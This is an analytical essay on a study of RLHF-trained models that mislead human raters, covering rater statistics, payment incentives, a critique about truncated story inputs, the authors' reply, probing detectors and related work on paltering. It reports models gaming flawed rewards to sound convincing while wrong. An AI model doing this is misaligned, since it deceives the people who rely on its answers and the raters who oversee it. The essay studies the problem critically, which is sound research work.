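Wen and colleagues considered whether they had happened to recruit a few people who were unusually easy to fool. They calculated each rater's error rate separately for the two models:

| | Raters with more errors after training | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 71% | 0.003 |
| Reading, general reward | 76% | 0.003 |
| Programs | 90% | 0.049 |

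The p values come from paired t-tests on the change in each rater's error rate. Each is the probability of seeing an average change at least as large as the one observed if the true average change were zero. Comparing each rater with themselves removes steady differences between people, such as skill or a habit of agreeing. A handful of gullible raters is unlikely to explain the results, especially for the reading task.

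The evidence for programs is weaker. Nine of the ten raters did worse, but the p value of 0.049 is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, and one different rater could have changed the result.

These tests treat the raters, but not the questions, as a sample. Each rater judged different questions for the two models, so part of any rater's change comes from which questions they received. Random assignment keeps this from favoring one model, but a mixed-effects regression with terms for both raters and questions would be a better test. The paired tests also use the overall error rate, which includes correct outputs that raters rejected, so they don't directly test the rise in false positives.

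Lower effort, another possible explanation, does not seem to account for the results on programs. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The timing data for the reading task are much less informative. Raters used the full three minutes for both models, so the time limit would have hidden any difference in how long they wanted to spend. A 5,000-token story has nearly 4,000 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, so raters could only search it for relevant passages. A longer argument left them less time to search. If the trained model's arguments were longer, some raters may have accepted a wrong answer because they ran out of time, without finding the argument especially convincing.

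Guessing is easier to rule out. A rater who clicked at random on the five-step confidence scale would accept 40% of outputs, because two of the five steps count as acceptance, and one who flipped a coin would accept 50%. So more guessing could not have raised the false-positive rates on the reading task to 65% and 70%.

Guessing could have raised the rate at which raters accepted incorrect programs from 29.6% to 47.9% only if about 90% of judgments had become coin flips. The acceptance rate for correct programs, which was probably about 65% before training, would then have fallen to nearly 50%, but it hardly changed.

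### The raters who did not pass the training phase

Wen and colleagues initially hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task. After each person had judged ten outputs as training, the researchers kept 35 reading raters and 10 programming raters. They removed reading raters with very low accuracy, particularly those who showed "blind agreement" with the model's arguments. They removed programming raters whose explanations looked like ChatGPT's or who were very careless, for example by writing tests in the wrong format.

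This screening can't have created the difference between the models, because it happened before the main experiment and the same people then judged both models without knowing which was which. But it does affect the size of the result.

Suppose that the ten people removed from the reading task would have accepted every output. Including them would change the results for the task-specific reward as follows:

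| | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 35 raters who remained | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24 points |
| All 45 | 54.1% | 72.9% | 19 points |

The published rates would thus be too low for an unscreened group, and the published increase would be too large, because people who agree with everything can't agree more often when the arguments improve. Screening matters even more for programs, where 10 of the 20 recruits left. If those 10 would have accepted wrong programs from both models equally often, the rise among all 20 would have been 9 points instead of 18.

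The bias could also run the other way. Someone who accepts nearly every wrong argument in a short training session may be a careful reader who is easily persuaded, not a blind agreer. If the ten people removed would have accepted 40% of wrong answers before RLHF and all of them afterwards, the rise among all 45 would have been 32 points. The phrase "blind agreement" suggests that the removed raters were more likely agreeing blindly, but ten judgments per person are too few to be sure. Reporting how they judged each kind of output would help.

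### What the confidence reports can show

Wen and colleagues also found that raters misjudged outputs more confidently after RLHF. For reading questions, more of the wrong answers received 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. The researchers suggest this is because raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

The payments make these figures hard to interpret. Raters of programs earned $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence and $4 for one given with 75%. They earned $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong verdict given with 75% confidence and $1 for a wrong one given with 100%. If q is the probability that a rater's preferred verdict is right, the expected payments are

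100% confidence: 9q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 8q

75% confidence: 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

unsure: 2.

| Belief that the verdict is right | Claim 100% | Claim 75% | Say "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 90% | $8.20 | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Claiming certainty pays more than claiming 75% whenever q is above one in six, and more than answering "unsure" whenever q is above one in eight. A rater's preferred verdict is always at least 50% likely to be right, so claiming certainty always pays the most. A rater with no idea whether a program works would earn an average of $5 by picking a side at random and claiming to be sure.

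The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" and acknowledge that this was not a proper scoring rule, so they advise against treating the reported confidence levels as true probabilities. For reading questions, raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, whatever confidence they reported, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence or to report it accurately.

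The payments do not invalidate the false-positive rates, because a rater still earned the most by choosing the more likely verdict. But the payments may have raised both models' rates by turning some "unsure" responses, which count as rejections, into acceptances.

The comparison between models also keeps some value. The same people judged both models' outputs under the same payments and without knowing the source, so something about the outputs, not the payments alone, led them to claim certainty about more wrong answers after RLHF.

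But the comparison can't show how much their beliefs changed. Suppose a rater who wants to earn as much as possible thinks one wrong program has a 45% chance of being correct and another has a 55% chance. The rater will report certainty that the first is wrong and certainty that the second is correct, so a small difference in belief moves the report from one end of the scale to the other. Many raters evidently did not follow this strategy, since they often chose 75%, but we can't tell how much the payments influenced each report. The confidence data therefore confirm that raters judged the two models' outputs differently, but add little to the acceptance rates.

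The claim that these outputs misled these raters is well supported for the reading task. Raters accepted the same wrong answer more often when it came with a different argument, and none of the usual kinds of noise explains the results. For the programming task, the claim is plausible but rests on ten people and a less exact comparison.

### Did RLHF cause it?

The initial and trained models differ only in the additional training, so something about that training changed the outputs. To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues trained the same initial models with a perfect reward, given only when the answer was correct or the program passed every official test.

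Raters then judged outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness increased, and false positives rose much less than with the flawed rewards. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the answer, so the arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure". In the programming task, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

This control is good evidence that the imperfect rewards mattered. If extra training alone had made wrong outputs more convincing, training with the perfect reward should have had a similar effect. The control also shows that the training procedure could improve correctness when the reward favored it.

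The main result comes from three models, each trained with a different reward, and repeating the training can give different results. Chandna and colleagues repeated it with the general reward and found a similar pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They did not show the new outputs to human raters.

Calling the cause "RLHF" is also slightly inaccurate for the programs, because no human rated anything during that training. The reward came from two simple tests chosen to resemble what raters do. The experiment shows that training against a weak check can produce programs that pass similar weak checks by people, and this probably applies to many kinds of training, including those that use no human feedback.

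### Intended and unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues use the term "U-Sophistry" for misleading behavior that developers did not intend, and "I-Sophistry" for misleading behavior that researchers induce on purpose. The distinction depends on the training data, rewards and instructions. One example of I-Sophistry they cite is a "sleeper agent" model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write vulnerable code when a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. Another is an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which the instructions told a model to deceive people.

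The researchers also tested whether probing, a method for detecting the intended kind, works on the unintended kind. Probing looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates honest outputs from deceptive ones. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Probing scored 99.3% on incorrect programs from the sleeper agent but little better than 50% on those from the RLHF-trained model.

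The result is a reason not to test detectors only on models deliberately trained to misbehave. But it doesn't show that the RLHF-trained model was deceptive. A small model may write a faulty program without representing it internally as faulty, in which case there would be no deception for a probe to detect.

Wen and colleagues present their training as a standard process with innocuous rewards and data. Most of the study's importance depends on that being true, because researchers already knew that models could mislead people when trained or instructed to do so.

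### The story that the reward model never saw

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on the study but found two problems in the code for the reading task. One was that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could judge whether an argument sounded right but could not check it against the story.

The model under training did not receive most of the story either. The code cut the text to fit a limit of about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened text still contained enough information to settle each question, and in about 86% to 88% of cases it did not. This figure depends on GPT-4o's judgment, though GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full text.

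Under these conditions, a model could rarely increase its reward by finding the right answer, but it could do so by making its argument sound better, for instance by inventing quotations that the reward model couldn't check.

The missing text may also explain why the models favored one answer letter. The initial model chose B 88.5% of the time, and when Chandna and colleagues repeated the RLHF training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. A model that always answers B is wrong whenever the right answer is A, however easy the question, so its errors are more like those of an adviser in a consultancy than typical natural errors.

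The critics then trained a corrected version with the general reward, giving the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could process longer texts. They also told the model to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to 50%.

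In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and most of the other changes but, as in the original study, withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model being trained. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The critics attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but the newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference, because the pattern did not appear in this run even though the text was missing. However, the original fall in accuracy was only about 2 points, so its absence is not a large change.

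The corrected run is strong evidence that RLHF can improve accuracy on this task when the models can read the story. The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and the run doesn't show whether those wrong answers became more convincing, because the critics did not repeat the human study.

Even if the errors were just as misleading as the original model's, the practical consequences would be different. Suppose training raised the false-positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Raters would be more likely to accept any given wrong answer, but they would accept fewer overall, because there would be fewer to accept. The number accepted per 100 answers judged would fall from about 24 (0.51 × 46.7) to about 20 (0.28 × 70.2).

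The critique is less developed for the other two results. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain with the task-specific reward, although that reward model also lacked the story. For programs, they found that the training code truncated roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A model may have learned to write dense programs to stay within this limit, which could explain why raters found them harder to read. They did not train a corrected programming model to test this.

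### The reply

The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, posted in December 2025. They describe the study as a "model organism" (a simplified system built to study a problem) and say that flaws in the reward models were part of its design. They did not instruct or train the model to deceive people, and did not explicitly reward deception. In their view, a flawed reward model differs enough from a real human rater that the resulting deception of humans can be called unintended.

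They also defend the two disputed choices as realistic. They withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long text. They point out that raters in earlier debate experiments could not read the story either. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to process long texts. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

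The defense of the reward model is only partly convincing. Raters in the debate experiments had help that this reward model lacked, such as software that checked whether quotations came from the story. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study had the story on screen and three minutes to search it. The reward model therefore had less access to the story than the raters it was supposed to represent. Still, developers may face a similar problem when they train models on questions whose answers nobody involved can check.

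Shortening the story is harder to defend as ordinary practice, because a developer who wanted correct answers and noticed that most of the questions had become unanswerable would fix the problem before training. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these choices. That is slightly too strong, since an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could not have inferred what each model actually received.

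### Would ordinary RLHF do the same?

The study's reading models learned under conditions where honesty did almost nothing to earn them a reward, and its programming model learned from two simple tests. Both cases show what can happen when a model can easily earn a reward without being right. They don't show how often this happens when developers give their models the necessary information and use stronger checks.

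Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three models and measured only accuracy, so their critique does not establish the opposite either. They accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems optimized for users' approval. But they doubt that the original study reveals much about how strong the effect is when developers train on feedback from paid annotators.

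Other research suggests that the concern extends beyond shortened stories. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. On questions testing political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) each increased by about 4%. These figures describe the text and its ratings, but they don't show whether people who read a wrong answer were more likely to believe it.

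The missing experiment is a repeat of the original human study with the corrected models. Raters would judge the same wrong answers from the model before and after training, and a third group would see the answers alone. The study would need more questions than before because the corrected model makes fewer errors. If errors before and after training were independent, both models would be wrong on about 14% of questions (0.51 × 0.28), so it would take about 700 questions to find 100 that both got wrong. If the model erred after training only on questions it had also got wrong before, about 360 would be enough.
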